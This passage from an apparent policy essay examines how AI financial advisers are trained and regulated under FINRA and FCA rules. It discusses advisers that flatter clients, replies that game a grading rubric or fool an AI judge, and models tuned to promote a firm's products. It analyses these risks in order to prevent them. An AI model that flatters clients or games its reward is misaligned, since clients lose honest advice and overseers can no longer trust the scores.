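FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, comes closest to discussing training. Its *GenAI* warns that AI agents with "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could make decisions that harm investors. An agent that learned from investors' thumbs-up ratings to encourage overtrading would be an example. But the warning is part of a list of risks, and the guidance doesn't tell firms which rewards to use or avoid.

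FINRA also suggests that firms test AI tools for accuracy, monitor their answers and record which version of a model they used. Its binding requirements are older rules on supervision and communications. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a communication with the public, which the firm must review and keep. According to McGuireWoods (2025), FINRA has also reminded firms to review the nudges in their mobile apps. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported in January 2026 that FINRA was still asking firms how they use AI agents.

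Britain's Consumer Duty could affect training indirectly. If a bank trained its adviser on ratings and clients ended up in poor investments as a result, the bank could be in breach of its duty to act to deliver good outcomes. The regulator would look at what happened to customers, so it might not discover the cause until many of them had lost money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI commissioned by the FCA, found that the Duty works well while people still make the decisions. It becomes harder to apply when an AI agent makes thousands of small decisions that the client never sees.

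Targeted support is a newer service for people who don't pay for full financial advice. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that firms could offer it to at least 18 million people within a decade. For example, a firm might identify customers who have more than £10,000 in cash and no plans to spend it, and suggest an investment fund designed for people in that position. The firm must tell them that the suggestion is for a group, and it must regularly review how the service is working.

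Targeted support is an awkward fit for a chatbot that remembers a client's whole financial history. To keep it distinct from full advice, the FCA bars firms from defining groups in such detail that they are effectively assessing an individual. A general chatbot can give much more personal recommendations without following these rules, and Mills reports that regulated firms consider this unfair.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. In July, Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary of regulated advice within three to six months. In October, an FCA board member acknowledged that the boundary was blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*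 (2026) reported the same day that the FCA was adding six of Mills's seven recommendations to its existing work and planned to test how firms use AI. For now, the FCA is urging chatbot providers to explain the limits of their financial guidance, which would not change what the chatbots recommend.

### Paternalism

A client might reasonably ask why a developer's idea of good advice should count for more than their own. The client may have thought carefully about the share, and the developer doesn't know that the client's grandparent founded the company.

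This objection only partly applies to the sample rubric, which scores what the adviser explains, not what the client does next. An adviser could explain the cost of keeping the share, listen to the client's reason and then help them keep it without losing any points, so the client's aims still determine what happens to the money. The outside standard covers factual matters, such as whether the purchase price predicts a recovery. If the client simply dislikes realising a loss, the adviser can say that keeping the share costs about $315 a year in this case, without deciding whether the dislike is a mistake.

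Anderson and colleagues would give users more control by letting them choose the adviser's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks them through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. The adviser would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism would remain, because default settings and the names of the roles can influence what people choose.

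If honest advice is optional, the people who most need it may not choose it, as happened in the German brokerage experiment. A developer could let clients choose how much the adviser challenges them, but have it mention serious risks and costs whatever they choose.

### Standards that are wrong or written for profit

Human advisers in Canada bought the same expensive, poorly performing funds they recommended to clients, so expert raters could easily pass common mistakes on to the AI. One safeguard is to check experts' judgments against evidence before using their ratings. An expert who prefers last year's best fund to a cheap index fund should have to justify that choice with data on later returns.

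A rubric can also limit which biases a model learns. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a model that recommends jobs, switching an increasing share of the preferred answers in its training labels to ones that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on, and it spread to film recommendations too. Models trained with a rubric changed little, because the rubric had a criterion for treating people differently but none for which group benefited.

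A rubric that scored fees and diversification but not recent performance would make experts' enthusiasm for last year's winners less likely to affect the reward. Some of it could still affect the reward through a related criterion, such as how confident the answer sounds. If the rubric rewarded active trading, choosing different raters would not fix that.

A company could also write the standard to suit itself. Gaebler and colleagues showed how easy this might be by changing the weights on political arguments. The trained models moved left or right according to the weights, even on topics not covered in training, and the range was comparable to the differences among existing models. A company that sells funds could add a few points for advice that recommends them. Mills warns that an AI service could look neutral even though a firm has optimised it for "engagement, conversion or revenue".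 The Bayreuth chatbot experiment showed how effective such hidden promotion can be.

Client ratings don't solve this problem, since a company can combine them with any commercial reward it likes. An auditor can at least inspect an explicit rubric. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each version of an assistant is optimised for and to publish test results after major updates. But a company might not use the rubric it publishes, so auditors would also need to pose as clients and check the recommendations. To give people an alternative, Mills suggests AI agents that clients control themselves and a public-interest service that helps people with their finances.

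### The same advice for everyone

If every developer used the same standard, millions of clients might buy the same funds and sell them on the same day. Mills worries that firms relying on the same models could produce herding and a narrower range of outcomes for consumers. More than half of the recommendations on Mezzi were already for a single American fund.

Some uniformity in advice is harmless or even useful, because nearly everyone benefits from low fees and diversification. Uniformity is more dangerous when the adviser tells all its clients to react to the same news, or ignores differences in when they need their money.

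The same principles can produce different advice for different clients. To check that they do, a developer could give the adviser pairs of clients who differ in one respect. If one client needs the money in thirty years and the other in two, the recommendations should differ, and a standard that produced the same advice for both would be too uniform. If the clients differ only in their opinion of the share, the recommendation should stay the same, because an adviser that changed it would still be flattering clients.

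### Clients who leave for a more agreeable adviser

An honest adviser does little good if its clients switch to one that praises their patience. General-purpose chatbots are a readily available alternative, and Mills found that about 26% of British adults trust them for financial advice. Stricter rules that apply only to regulated firms might therefore send more people to services with weaker protection.

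It is unclear how many clients would leave an adviser who disagreed with them. When Kapadia and colleagues asked people to rank three styles of advice, 47% put the expert style first, compared with 29% for the online community style and 24% for the AI style. So people don't always want the chattiest adviser. But all three styles gave the same recommendation, and the ranking therefore doesn't show how clients respond to disagreement. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to an AI that took their side, whereas those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly disliked additional flattery.

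A company that adopted the standard alone would take a bigger risk than one whose competitors also had to meet it. Extending the rules to general chatbots would narrow the gap, but it could also discourage developers from answering useful questions. The optional mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would avoid a direct contest, but it wouldn't protect clients who never switch it on.

### Approval for tone, an outside standard for substance

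A developer may be able to keep more clients by using their ratings to decide only how the adviser phrases its advice, not what it recommends. Suppose a model writes four replies to the client with the losing share. The rubric scores and predicted approval in this example are invented.

| Reply | Rubric score | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 100 | 35% |
| Tactful correction | 100 | 60% |
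| Vague reply that games the rubric | 0 | 75% |
| Praise for the client's patience | 0 | 80% |

Approval alone would favour praise, and the rubric alone doesn't separate the two corrections. A weighted average of the two scores selects the tactful correction only if the rubric has more than about 17% of the weight. Below that, high approval outweighs the low rubric score for bad advice. It is safer to reject any reply that scores below 75 on the rubric and select the one with the highest approval from the rest, because approval then can't make up for a failing rubric score.

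Requiring a total of 75 would still let the model fail the honesty criterion every time, because that criterion is worth only 25 points. The developer should require a separate pass on it. The judge also has to be reliable. If it mistakenly gives the vague reply 100 points, approval will favour that reply over the tactful correction, and training will teach the model to write similar replies. Adding approval therefore increases the pressure on the model to find answers that fool the judge.

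The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive makes a similar division. It limits how often the model agrees with false beliefs but leaves the choice among answers that do agree to raters.

Another option is to write the advice in two stages. One model receives the client's circumstances and aims, but not their opinion of the share, and produces the recommendation. A second model explains it to the client, and only this model is trained on the client's ratings. As with the input filters tested by Zhao and colleagues, the difficulty is removing the opinion without removing relevant information.

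However, changing the tone of advice can also change its substance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The second model could learn to turn "move $4,000 into an index fund" into "you might consider diversifying at some point", which sounds kinder but is different advice. To catch this, the developer could show only the final reply to a separate reader, human or AI, and ask how much the client should move, where to and why. If the reader can't answer, the reply should fail, even if the client liked it.
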